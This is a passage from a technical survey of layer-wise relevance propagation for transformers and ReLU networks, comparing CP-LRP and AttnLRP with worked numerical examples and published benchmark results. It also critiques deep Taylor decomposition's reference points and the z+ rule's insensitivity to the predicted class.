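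In RMSNorm, the relevances that gradient × input assigns can cancel out. With inputs (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the first output is 0.849. Ignoring the tiny ε, gradient × input assigns 0.543 to the first input and −0.543 to the second. Each number makes sense on its own, since the second input does shrink the first output, but they sum to zero, so an LRP rule that divided by their sum would fail. Voita and colleagues also apply their formula to LayerNorm. Keeping only the positive terms avoids the division by zero but discards the suppressing effect of inputs like the second one here.

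Ali and colleagues instead hold the standard deviation constant. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, which is linear. For example, inputs of (3, 1) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs are 1 and −1. The first output is half the first input minus half the second, so the two inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5 from it. If the divisor in RMSNorm is also held constant, the division passes each output's relevance to the input in the same position.

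AttnLRP uses the same rule, but Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion at zero. There, the derivative of each output is zero with respect to every input except the corresponding one. Only that input remains, so they assign it the bias as well, which gives the identity rule.

The derivation makes little use of Taylor's theorem, because any slope would have led to the same rule. With ε = 10⁻⁶ under the root, the slope of RMSNorm at zero is 1/√ε = 1,000. The first-order term for an input of 3 is then 3,000, while the output is 0.849. The remainder of about −2,999 goes into the bias, and adding it back recovers the output exactly. As with the identity rule for sigmoids, the rule follows from conservation once the expansion has excluded the other inputs.

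This treatment leaves out how one activation can suppress another. If the second input in the RMSNorm example rises from 4 to 40, the first output falls from 0.849 to 0.106, but the second input still gets no relevance for that output. However, expanding at the actual input instead loses nearly all the relevance, so I would accept this omission more readily in a normalisation layer than in attention, where we often want to explain the choice of token.

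### Implementing the rules with modified gradients

Like the identity rule, these rules can be implemented in ordinary gradient software without a special backward pass, by holding part of the calculation constant (*detach* in PyTorch). Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights and the standard deviation constant, then run gradient × input on the modified network. On a dataset of film reviews, their explanations took an average of 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for ordinary gradient × input, because there were fewer derivatives to calculate.

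Arras and colleagues extend the approach to AttnLRP and prove that it reproduces each rule. In the table, square brackets mark the parts that the software holds constant.

| Operation | Forward calculation | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | unchanged | z rule |
| Attention output in CP-LRP | Σ_i [s_i] · v_i | all relevance to the values |
| Product ab in AttnLRP | ½ab + [½ab] | half to each factor |
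| Softmax in AttnLRP | unchanged | R_i = x_i(R_i^out − s_i Σ_j R_j^out) |
| LayerNorm in both | (x_i − mean) / [standard deviation] | linear layer with a fixed scale |

For the product, the derivative with respect to a is ½b, because the second half counts as a constant. Multiplying by a gives ½ab, so each factor receives half of the relevance.

The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's rule already is gradient × input. Let g_j be the derivative of the network's output with respect to weight j, so that R_j^out = s_j g_j. The chain rule then gives

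R_i = x_i · Σ_j s_j(δ_ij − s_i) g_j = x_i(R_i^out − s_i Σ_j R_j^out)

AttnLRP and plain gradient × input therefore treat the softmax identically. They differ in how they treat products, normalisation layers and activation functions.

The gradient version of the z rule also never divides by a neuron's output, so it doesn't need the ε rule's small constant, which Arras and colleagues note can distort the result. They show that the z⁺ rule can be implemented the same way if the software multiplies the sum of the positive contributions by a constant ratio that restores the original output.

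The disadvantage is that somebody has to find and rewrite the relevant lines in every new model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) works with elementary operations instead of layers. Its method, DynamicLRP, takes the graph of operations that PyTorch and similar frameworks record for calculating gradients, and passes relevance instead of derivatives back through it, from the output to the inputs and parameters.

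Arras and colleagues suggest testing an implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero and checking that the relevances of the input tokens add up to the logit. This works for CP-LRP but not directly for AttnLRP, because the softmax keeps some of the relevance even in a network without biases. A shortfall could then come from either the rule or a mistake in the code, so it is safer to run the test with the attention weights held constant before switching to AttnLRP.

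## How the treatments of softmax compare on trained models

The two main treatments of the attention softmax in trained transformers are AttnLRP, which propagates relevance through the softmax, and CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights constant. AttnLRP does better in its developers' experiments, but CP-LRP more closely matches the effects of removing single words.

### What the tests measure

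A removal test, like the one used for gated layers, deletes the inputs one by one in two runs, one starting with the most relevant input and the other with the least relevant. The score is the difference between the average outputs of the two runs. Suppose the output is 5a + 2b + c, and all three inputs are 1. Deleting a, b and c in that order gives outputs of 8, 3, 1 and 0, which average 3. The opposite order gives 8, 7, 5 and 0, which average 5, so the score is 2.

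A removal test uses only the order of the relevances, so (5, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) both score 2. We therefore can't use it to check whether a rule leaves the right amount of relevance on a bias. Deleting many words also produces text unlike the training data, and the result depends on what replaces them. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge both problems and use the difference between the two runs to reduce them. They replace each token's representation with zeros, which is also the hidden reference of LRP's token relevances. This choice may help LRP methods in general, but it gives AttnLRP no obvious advantage over CP-LRP.

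An annotated test compares the heatmap with the words that people have marked as the correct evidence. The test is valid only if the model used those words, and it can fail to show how the two methods differ. In the car example, a good explanation of the attention pattern would highlight "colour" as well as "red", but only "red" is part of the answer.

Leave-one-out is another name for occlusion, here applied mostly to single tokens. It measures how the model's output actually changes when part of the input is removed. For a linear function without a constant, setting each input to zero in turn gives exactly the relevances of the z rule. Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every token, which makes methods that need only a single backward pass attractive.

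However, a token can matter even if removing it alone changes nothing. When researchers mask a token in an attention head, the softmax redistributes its weight s_i among the others. The output changes from y to (y − s_i v_i)/(1 − s_i), so the leave-one-out score is

y − (y − s_i v_i)/(1 − s_i) = s_i(v_i − y)/(1 − s_i)

If all the tokens have the value 3, every leave-one-out score is zero although the output is 3. With the earlier attention scores of (2, 1, 0) and values of (3, 1, 0), leave-one-out gives 1.51, −0.40 and −0.22, while CP-LRP gives 2.00, 0.24 and 0. Masking the second token raises the output because its value is below the attention-weighted average, but CP-LRP gives it positive relevance. So CP-LRP doesn't necessarily match leave-one-out, even in a single head.

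### The experiments by AttnLRP's developers

Achtibat and colleagues ran removal tests on LLaMA 2, with 4,000 texts from film reviews and 4,000 from Wikipedia, and on a vision transformer, with 3,200 ImageNet images. They also had Mixtral and Flan-T5 answer questions about a passage. For the questions the models got right, they scored how often the most relevant token was in the marked answer.

| Method | LLaMA 2, reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers | ViT-B-16, images |
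|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.54 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 2.53 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 6.19 |

AttnLRP has the highest score in every column, with a tie on Flan-T5. Gradient × input is hardly better than random on LLaMA 2, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients. Integrated gradients used only 20 points along its path, so a finer approximation might have scored higher.

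Gradient-weighted attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers, weighted by their gradients, and ignores most of the rest of the network. It still finds the answer almost as often as AttnLRP on Mixtral and equally often on Flan-T5, so finding one token of the answer is a fairly easy test. A second measure is the overlap between positive relevance and the marked answer. On Mixtral, AttnLRP scores 0.72 on this measure, lower than the 0.83 of AtMan, which suppresses the attention to one token at a time.

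On LLaMA 2, about half of AttnLRP's improvement over CP-LRP came from its attention rules, and the rest came from splitting relevance equally in the gated feed-forward layers. Achtibat and colleagues tested this by starting with CP-LRP and replacing its rules one type of layer at a time. Changing only the attention rules raised the scores from 1.72 to 2.09 on reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia.

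On Mixtral, the attention rules raised the score from 0.50 to 0.70, the rules for gated layers raised it to 0.78, and the rules for routing layers raised it to 0.96. Routing layers use a softmax to weight the outputs of several feed-forward networks, called experts, and only the highest-scoring experts take part. CP-LRP's original paper discussed neither gated layers nor routing, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the method by treating the gates and routing weights as constants. More than half of AttnLRP's lead on Mixtral therefore comes from layers where it was compared with this extension, not with CP-LRP as published.

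CP-LRP can also refer to different implementations in different papers. Arras and colleagues point out that early LRP implementations for transformers used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the activations of the feed-forward layers. A low score for one version is therefore not necessarily evidence against holding the attention weights constant.

For vision transformers, the rule in the linear layers matters much more than the softmax. The CP-LRP score of 2.53 comes from using the ε rule throughout, while AttnLRP uses the γ rule in the linear and convolutional layers outside attention. Achtibat and colleagues also tested CP-LRP with the γ rule:

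| Model | CP-LRP with ε | CP-LRP with γ | AttnLRP with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| ViT-L-16 | 4.96 | 6.97 | 7.17 |
| ViT-L-32 | 4.07 | 5.99 | 6.06 |

Switching from ε to γ adds between 1.9 and 3.5 to the score, while sending relevance through the softmax adds at most 0.2. On ViT-L-32, sending relevance through the softmax adds 0.07, and each of the two scores has a standard error of 0.04. Achtibat and colleagues chose the values of γ using removal tests, so the scores probably overstate how well these settings would work on a new model.

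Their example heatmaps show the kind of mistake that explains some of the differences. LLaMA 2 was given a passage about Mount Everest and correctly began its answer about the height climbers reached in 1922. AttnLRP gave the most relevance to the correct number, while CP-LRP concentrated relevance on the start-of-text marker and also highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts". When Mixtral was given a question whose answer was "France", CP-LRP gave the most relevance to "Normandy". This misplaces the answer, but "Normandy" could still have helped the model find it.

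Achtibat and colleagues also used AttnLRP to find influential neurons in a smaller language model, Phi-1.5. After the words "Ice bears live in the", they switched off a neuron associated with cold places and strongly amplified one associated with sweets. The model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the neurons can affect the output, but it isn't evidence for AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax, because both neurons are in feed-forward layers, which CP-LRP can also explain.

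The grammar test by Arras and colleagues provides better annotations than the question-answering test, because the verb form has to match its subject. In the grammar test, the best method beats gradient × input by a large margin, which is strong evidence that careful propagation rules work better than raw gradients. It is weaker evidence on how to treat the softmax, since a subject can score well through its value alone. The test is also not fully independent of AttnLRP's developers, because the two teams overlap and Achtibat and colleagues thank Arras for feedback on their paper.

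### Agreement with leave-one-out

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on BERT, a 12-layer language model. They used it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with short texts from the SST dataset and long ones from IMDB. They masked each token in turn and correlated the changes in the output with the relevances. They also ran removal tests.

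| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is more than twice AttnLRP's. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. However, CP-LRP not only avoids the softmax but also gives the values all the relevance instead of half. To separate these effects, we would need a third version that gives the values half the relevance and leaves the other half on the attention weights.

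The first row of the table is a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the correct answer. On IMDB, its own ranking scores only 3.14 in the removal test, less than half the score of either LRP method. Redundancy is a likely cause. If a long review calls a film "superb", "moving" and "brilliant", removing any one of these words may hardly change the prediction, so leave-one-out ranks all three low. But removing them together could reverse it. (The IMDB removal test deleted blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removed single tokens, which may add to the difference.)

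You and colleagues also divide each map by its sum before calculating the correlation. If the sum is negative, this reverses the sign of every relevance in the map and therefore the sign of the correlation; a positive sum has no effect. The division could explain some of the low averages, particularly for methods whose sums vary in sign.

### The effect of each layer

To find out where the softmax rule causes trouble, You and colleagues switched individual layers from AttnLRP's attention rules to CP-LRP's. Layer 1 is closest to the input.

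| Layers that bypass the softmax | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 3 to 12 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 6.74 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

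On SST, the upper half of the network accounts for the whole improvement in correlation, and layer 10 has the largest effect of any single layer. You et al. conclude that the benefit is concentrated in the middle and later layers. The IMDB correlations don't support this very well. Bypassing the softmax in layers 1 to 6 helps more than bypassing it in layers 7 to 12, and bypassing it only in the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

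The measured effect of those last two layers also depends on the test. On IMDB, the same change that lowers the correlation raises the removal score from 6.36 to 6.67. The SST removal scores are erratic too. Bypassing layers 3 to 12 gives 0.95, and bypassing the first two layers as well reduces this to 0.79. You et al. give no standard errors, so some of these differences may be noise.

They suggest two reasons propagating relevance through the softmax could fail. First, equal scores still produce positive attention weights, which reflect the softmax's default behaviour instead of evidence from the input. This reason applies more to Voita and colleagues' equal shares than to AttnLRP, which gives no relevance to scores of zero. Second, the derivatives at the actual input may not predict the effect of removing a token, particularly if the scores are large but similar.

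A small calculation shows that AttnLRP does behave oddly with such scores. If the three scores are all 10 and the first weight has a relevance of 1, the scores receive

R₁ = 10 × (1 − 1/3) = 6.67

R₂ = R₃ = 10 × (0 − 1/3) = −3.33

Three scores of 0 give the same weights, but each score receives zero relevance. The large relevances also result from the rule's hidden reference at the origin. You et al. observed flatter attention in several middle and later layers, where such large relevances could be more common, but did not test whether they explain the results by layer.

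### One product, two explanations

You et al. also raise an objection that applies before any relevance reaches the softmax. They prove that AttnLRP's equal split of products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Earlier work had shown that LRP can violate this requirement in ReLU and batch-normalisation layers. The identity rule also violated it by explaining a sigmoid network and an equivalent tanh network differently.

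Their proof uses f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A program can multiply the first two inputs and then the third, or the last two and then the first. In the first case, AttnLRP gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's 12 so that x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. In the second case, x₁ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
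|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP on x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| AttnLRP on a single three-way product | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Achtibat and colleagues state their rule for any number of factors, so it gives each input a relevance of 8 if the software treats the calculation as one operation. The disagreement comes from applying the rule twice. A conservation check can't reveal this, because the relevances add up to 24 in all three versions.

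To test this on a trained network, You and colleagues classified small images of handwritten digits using attention layers without a softmax. One version of the layers calculated (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values. With the same weights, both versions compute the same function. AttnLRP's relevances for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, while those from integrated gradients were identical.

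Invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients is invariant, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two versions. None of these networks has a softmax, so AttnLRP's poor agreement here can't be due to its softmax rule.

In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two matrix products, so we can't regroup them in this way. But the problem can occur in Mixtral's routing layers, where a routing weight p multiplies an expert containing a gate g and a signal b. Calculating p(gb) gives the routing weight half the relevance, while calculating (pg)b gives it a quarter. Both produce the same output, so a programmer might choose one for speed without realising that it changes the explanation.

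CP-LRP doesn't solve this problem in general. If the last factor of x₁x₂x₃ always gets all the relevance, x₃ receives 24 under either grouping, but writing the product in reverse order gives all 24 to x₁. In attention, the distinction between weights and values is a reason to favour one factor, but an arbitrary product has no such distinction.

You et al. suggest treating larger attention blocks as single units, much as other researchers merge batch normalisation with a neighbouring layer. They have not developed a rule for this, and any such rule would still need a reference point or some other criterion for dividing the block's output.

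### Position vectors and recorded operations

Some later methods deal with related problems outside the softmax. Transformers need information about token order, and one way to provide it is to add a position vector to each token's vector. The subtitle of *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the missing ingredient in explaining transformers. If a token contributes 3 to a sum and its position contributes 1, the z rule gives the position a quarter of the relevance. A heatmap that counts only the token's share loses this quarter, even if every layer conserves relevance. Including the position's share restores the total but introduces another hidden reference, an all-zero position vector that need not correspond to any place in the text.

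DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, follows the operations that the software recorded while running the model. Normally an operation distributes relevance after receiving all of it from the operations above. "Promises" let the method postpone this step by storing the operation's forward calculation with its relevance rule. This makes LRP easier to apply to a new model, but the software records p(gb) and (pg)b differently even though they are equal. If each multiplication splits relevance equally, the relevance each factor receives still depends on how the product is grouped.

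*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) aims to attribute outputs to a model's components, not only to its input tokens. CP-LRP cannot explain queries and keys, which is a more serious drawback for this purpose, however well its token heatmaps perform.

### Why the results conflict

The choice of test accounts for much of the disagreement. On SST, with the same model and inputs, CP-LRP is far ahead in correlation with leave-one-out but slightly behind in the removal test.

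The results on film reviews are harder to explain because tests on two models give opposite results. On LLaMA 2, replacing only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's raises the removal score by 22%. On BERT, the same change lowers the score by 6% on reviews from the same collection. The gated layers can't be responsible, since both comparisons change only the attention rules. The models differ, but so do the removal procedures, since one removes single tokens and the other removes blocks of 16. Testing both models with the same procedure would show which difference matters.

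For a BERT-style classifier, CP-LRP seems the better default because it is simpler, conserves relevance in the attention layers and does about as well as AttnLRP in the removal tests. For models with gated layers or expert routing, good evidence supports AttnLRP's equal split in those layers. The evidence for its attention rules is also favourable on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, but it comes from the method's developers. Achtibat and colleagues changed the attention rules first and kept them for every later step, so they never tested CP-LRP's attention rule together with equal splitting elsewhere. Testing that combination would show whether explaining a modern language model requires passing relevance through the attention softmax.

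## Checking whether the reference points justify the explanation

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) conserves relevance whichever root its rules use, and removal tests check only the ranking of the inputs, so neither conservation nor removal tests can show whether the Taylor expansions behind a heatmap are valid. Sixt and Landgraf studied this question and concluded that the theory behind DTD either reduces to a form of gradient × input or allows almost any explanation.

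### A root in the wrong linear region

When we expand a whole ReLU network, the reference point should lie in the input's linear region, where the expansion is exact. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this requirement still applies when we expand layer by layer. At every layer, the reference point must stay in the region where the part of the network from that layer to the output has the same gradient as at the actual activations.

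DTD's rules don't check this. Consider a chain of two neurons with one input:

h = max(0, x − 1) and f = max(0, h − 2)

At x = 5, h is 4 and f is 2. DTD assigns these 2 units to h and then finds a root of h at x̃ = 1. But f is zero for every x below 3, so its slope at x̃ = 1 is zero. An actual Taylor expansion of f around this point would give x no relevance and leave both units in the remainder.

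DTD still assigns 2 to x because its training-free relevance model treats the ratio of h's relevance to its activation, 2/4 = 0.5, as a constant. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 4 gives 2. The total is correct, but the slope of f is 0 below x = 3 and 1 above, never 0.5. The valid root is x̃ = 3, where the slope on the active side is 1 and the distance is 2. The wrong slope does no harm here because the only input receives all the relevance, but with several inputs it can also change their shares.

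The same example shows why a zero output doesn't suffice to make a point a valid root. Sixt and Landgraf object on these grounds to the requirement that biases must not be positive, which they say was mainly meant to guarantee that the origin is a root. The gradient at the origin is also zero, as it was for the single neuron expanded there earlier, and every input with a positive output lies in a different region from the origin.

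### Reference points that stay fixed

Suppose we respect the linear regions and use one fixed reference point per region at every layer. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the relevances at the input are then

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. If the relevance at the reference point, R(x̃), is zero, each input receives its derivative times its difference from the reference. The reference points chosen for the hidden layers have disappeared from the formula.

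A small network shows where they go:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and f = h₁ + 2h₂

At (3, 2), both hidden neurons have an activation of 4, and f = 12. With a hidden reference of (1, 1), their relevances are h₁ − 1 = 3 and 2(h₂ − 1) = 6. With a hidden reference of (3, 0), they are h₁ − 3 = 1 and 2h₂ = 8. But the next step down uses only the derivatives of these expressions, so the constants drop out. The gradient of the summed relevances with respect to the inputs is (4, 1) in both cases. If the input reference is (2, 1), which lies in the same region, the inputs receive 4 and 1 with either hidden reference.

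Sixt and Landgraf consider a fixed reference point for each region legitimate and even convenient, because we would only need to search for a root once per region. Nothing in the theory rules it out. But it reduces the whole layer-by-layer procedure to a single gradient calculation, and DTD was supposed to be more stable than the gradient.

There is a good reason to want reference points that move. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the border between two regions, so two nearly identical images can have very different explanations. For positive inputs, a ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as

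max(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂) + max(0, ½(x₁ − x₂)) + max(0, ½(x₂ − x₁))

Gradient × input gives relevances of (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at the input (1, 1.01), a large jump for a small change in input. The z⁺ rule gives (0.51, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51) at the same inputs. It avoids the jump because its roots change with the input. This kind of continuity is a reasonable requirement for a heatmap.

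### Reference points that move

If a hidden layer's reference point depends on the activations, the next step of the decomposition includes the reference point's derivative. Sixt and Landgraf prove that this derivative can influence the relevances arbitrarily, because the theory does not restrict how the reference point may vary.

It takes very little to produce a strange result. Let f = h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and let the input be (3, 2). The obvious relevances are 3 and 2. For the hidden layer, choose the reference point

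h̃ = (h₂ − 2, 2 − h₂)

Its two numbers add up to zero for every input, so h₁ + h₂ is zero there, and at the actual input it is simply the origin. The relevances of the hidden neurons are

R₁ = h₁ − h₂ + 2 and R₂ = 2h₂ − 2

At the input these are 3 and 2, as expected. But R₁ now depends on h₂ as well as h₁, so some of it can pass to x₂. Expand R₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 2 around the root (3, 5). The first input equals its reference value and receives nothing. The second differs by −3 and has a derivative of −1, so it receives all 3 units. Expanding R₂ around the root (3, 1) gives x₂ the other 2. The heatmap then attributes the entire output to x₂, even though the network just adds the two inputs. Other roots of R₁ give other answers:

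| Root used for R₁ | Total relevance of x₁ | Total relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| (3, 5) | 0 | 5 |
| (5, 7) | −2 | 7 |

These expansions all have zero remainder, every row adds up to 5, and no root has a negative input. Sixt and Landgraf argue that a theory that can justify every explanation is not enough to support any of them.

Nobody would choose this hidden reference in practice, and committing to a rule such as z⁺ in advance removes the freedom to do so. But Taylor's theorem holds for the contrived reference too, so the choice of rule has to justify the explanation. Montavon and colleagues describe the root point as the one free variable when decomposing a whole classifier, while DTD has such a free choice at every neuron.

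### The random-network experiment

Sixt and Landgraf also tested where the rules' reference points fall. Their network had 10 inputs and three layers of 10 ReLUs, with random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and compared the network's gradient at each input with its gradient at the reference points. If the reference points were valid, the two gradients would always match.

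With the γ rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the reference points. The share was also below 100% for the w² rule, the z⁺ rule and the z rule, with the origin as the reference point for the z rule. The true share of valid points may be lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient.

A second count found that 13.85% of the γ rule's reference points produced exactly the same network output as the original input. Sixt and Landgraf object that such a point can't explain the output. But many of these cases may be harmless. In their pseudocode, the distance from the activations to the reference point is proportional to the neuron's relevance, so if a neuron has no relevance, its reference point is the activations themselves. Such a neuron passes the first test, fails the second, and contributes nothing to the heatmap.

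The pseudocode also leaves some doubt about which points the experiment measured. For the two-neuron chain, the paper's formula gives a root at x̃ = 1, because its step is large enough to cancel the activation of 4. The step in the pseudocode is only large enough to cancel the relevance of 2, giving x̃ = 3. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the points it tested were not the roots that DTD prescribes.

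The larger limitation is that the test used one small, untrained network. Sixt and Landgraf reasonably consider a single counterexample enough to disprove the claim that the roots are valid, but it doesn't tell us how often the roots fail in a trained image classifier. They expect worse results in deeper networks, which can have exponentially more linear regions, but Sattelberg et al. (2023) explain that counts in actual networks have differed from this theoretical maximum. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, found that training with different optimisation techniques leads to completely different linear regions, even when the networks reach similar accuracy. The 38.7% is therefore a reason to run the test on one's own network, but a poor estimate of the result.

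### Why all-positive rules forget the class

An invalid expansion could still produce a useful heatmap. The more practical worry is that some of DTD's heatmaps barely depend on the upper layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced this to the z⁺ rule, which another attribution method, Excitation Backpropagation, also uses.

Each backward step of the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. For simplicity, suppose every layer has two neurons and every step uses the same fractions. The first upper neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. The second upper neuron passes on 40% and 60%. We run this twice, once starting with all the relevance on the first neuron and once with all of it on the second.

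| Layers passed | Starting from the first neuron | Starting from the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The difference shrinks to 30% of its size at every layer, so after five layers the two explanations are practically identical, although they began with opposite targets. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, so multiplying it by any starting vector v gives a multiple of c. The starting vector therefore affects only the overall brightness of the heatmap, and scaling the map for display removes that effect.

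The proof in *When Explanations Lie* has an exception for matrices whose columns stay orthogonal. With non-negative entries, this means that two upper neurons never pass relevance to the same lower neuron. Evidence for cats and buses could stay separate in such a network, but ordinary layers mix their inputs.

Negative entries can prevent the convergence. Suppose the first neuron passes 150% of its relevance to one neuron in the next layer down and −50% to the other, and the second neuron passes −50% and 150%. Each layer still conserves the total, but the difference between the two explanations doubles at every layer. This helps explain why the z rule's explanations depend on the class and why the rule gives noisy maps when used in every layer.

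To measure how much a method ignores the later layers, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence, which tracks whether different starting vectors become parallel as the method propagates them back toward the input. A cosine of 0 means that the vectors are orthogonal, and 1 means that they point in the same direction and differ at most in length. In the example above, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.999 in three layers.

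Rank-one convergence is not the only explanation for insensitive heatmaps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) points out that Guided Backpropagation and the related method RectGrad are also insensitive, although their backward steps do not form a chain of non-negative matrices. It proposes that combining the weights of the active neurons builds up a pattern that resembles the input image, and that changing the network changes the heatmap only if it destroys this alignment between heatmap and input. If this theory is right, avoiding all-positive rules won't guarantee that a heatmap depends on the decision.

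### The defence from performance, and CLEVR-XAI

One can keep the rules without the Taylor justification. An engineer who needs to find a classifier's mistakes may reasonably care more about whether a rule works than about how it was derived. According to the same 2025 paper, many methods that are insensitive to weight changes perform well in occlusion tests.

The best-known evidence for the z⁺ rule is CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) that pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions such as "What colour is the small sphere?" Because the scenes are synthetic, the benchmark includes masks of the objects that each question concerns, and an explanation scores well if its relevance falls inside them. The z⁺ rule did particularly well. Arras, Osman and Samek suggested that the convergence found in 2020 might become important only in networks with very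 many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup by training a relation network, which answers questions by comparing pairs of positions in the image. Its accuracy was 93.47%, close to the 93.3% in the original study. For 1,000 examples, they compared the heatmap for the correct answer with two others: one for a wrong answer from the same category, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and one for a different question about the same image.

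Changing the answer made no visible difference to the heatmaps, but changing the question moved the relevance to other objects. It also produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1, the largest possible after scaling.

Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network's architecture. The image part of the network produces an 8 × 8 grid of features, so there are 64 positions and 4,096 pairs. The network attaches a representation of the question to every pair. Because the image and question parts are trained together, a relevant position matches the question well and produces strong activations. The z⁺ rule assigns more relevance to strong activations, so the heatmap highlights the right object without depending on how the final layers choose between answers. Retraining those layers to answer "sphere" for every cube would leave the heatmap unchanged.

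This is a convincing account of how a method can pass the benchmark and still ignore the answer. The comparison of answers is less conclusive than it looks, though. If the question is what shape the red object is, the evidence for "sphere" and "cube" is in the same place, so a perfect explanation of either answer would highlight the red object. The two maps should differ in sign or fine detail, but the z⁺ rule can't show negative evidence. Comparing answers supported by different objects would be a better test. Iwana and colleagues ran an experiment closer to this, in which masking the patch selected by LRP made the second class more probable.

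Composite rules that use the z rule in the upper layers partly address the problem, but Sixt and Landgraf object that the convolutional layers below still use z⁺. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 output, the upper layers can make each of 64 patches brighter or darker, but they hardly affect the pattern within a patch. That may be enough to tell a zebra from an elephant standing next to it, but it would help little in finding out whether the classifier recognised the zebra by its stripes or its outline.

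Sixt and Landgraf don't see how to repair the theory, and they recommend using several explanation methods and several quality measures. I think good test performance is a fair reason to use a rule only if the test could have revealed the suspected failure. For example, removal tests on photographs of single objects can't reveal that a map ignores the class.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans and colleagues proposed another test, in which we add a constant to every input and adjust the biases of the first layer to cancel it. For instance, the same image could be encoded with brightness values from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Every neuron has the same activation as before, so the explanation should be the same too.

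The earlier neuron has weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1, so the input (3, 2) gives an output of 3. If we add 1 to both inputs, making them (4, 3), changing the bias to −2 keeps the output at 3.

| Method | Relevances before the shift | Relevances after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (6, −2) | (8, −3) |
| z rule | (4.5, −1.5) | (4.8, −1.8) |
| w² rule | (2.4, 0.6) | (2.4, 0.6) |
| z^B rule, with its range shifted too | (2.25, 0.75) | (2.25, 0.75) |

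Gradient × input and the z rule fail because they implicitly use zero as the reference point, and the shift changes which input is zero. The w² rule passes because it depends only on the weights and the neuron's output. The z^B rule passes because the darkest and brightest possible values it uses shift with the image.

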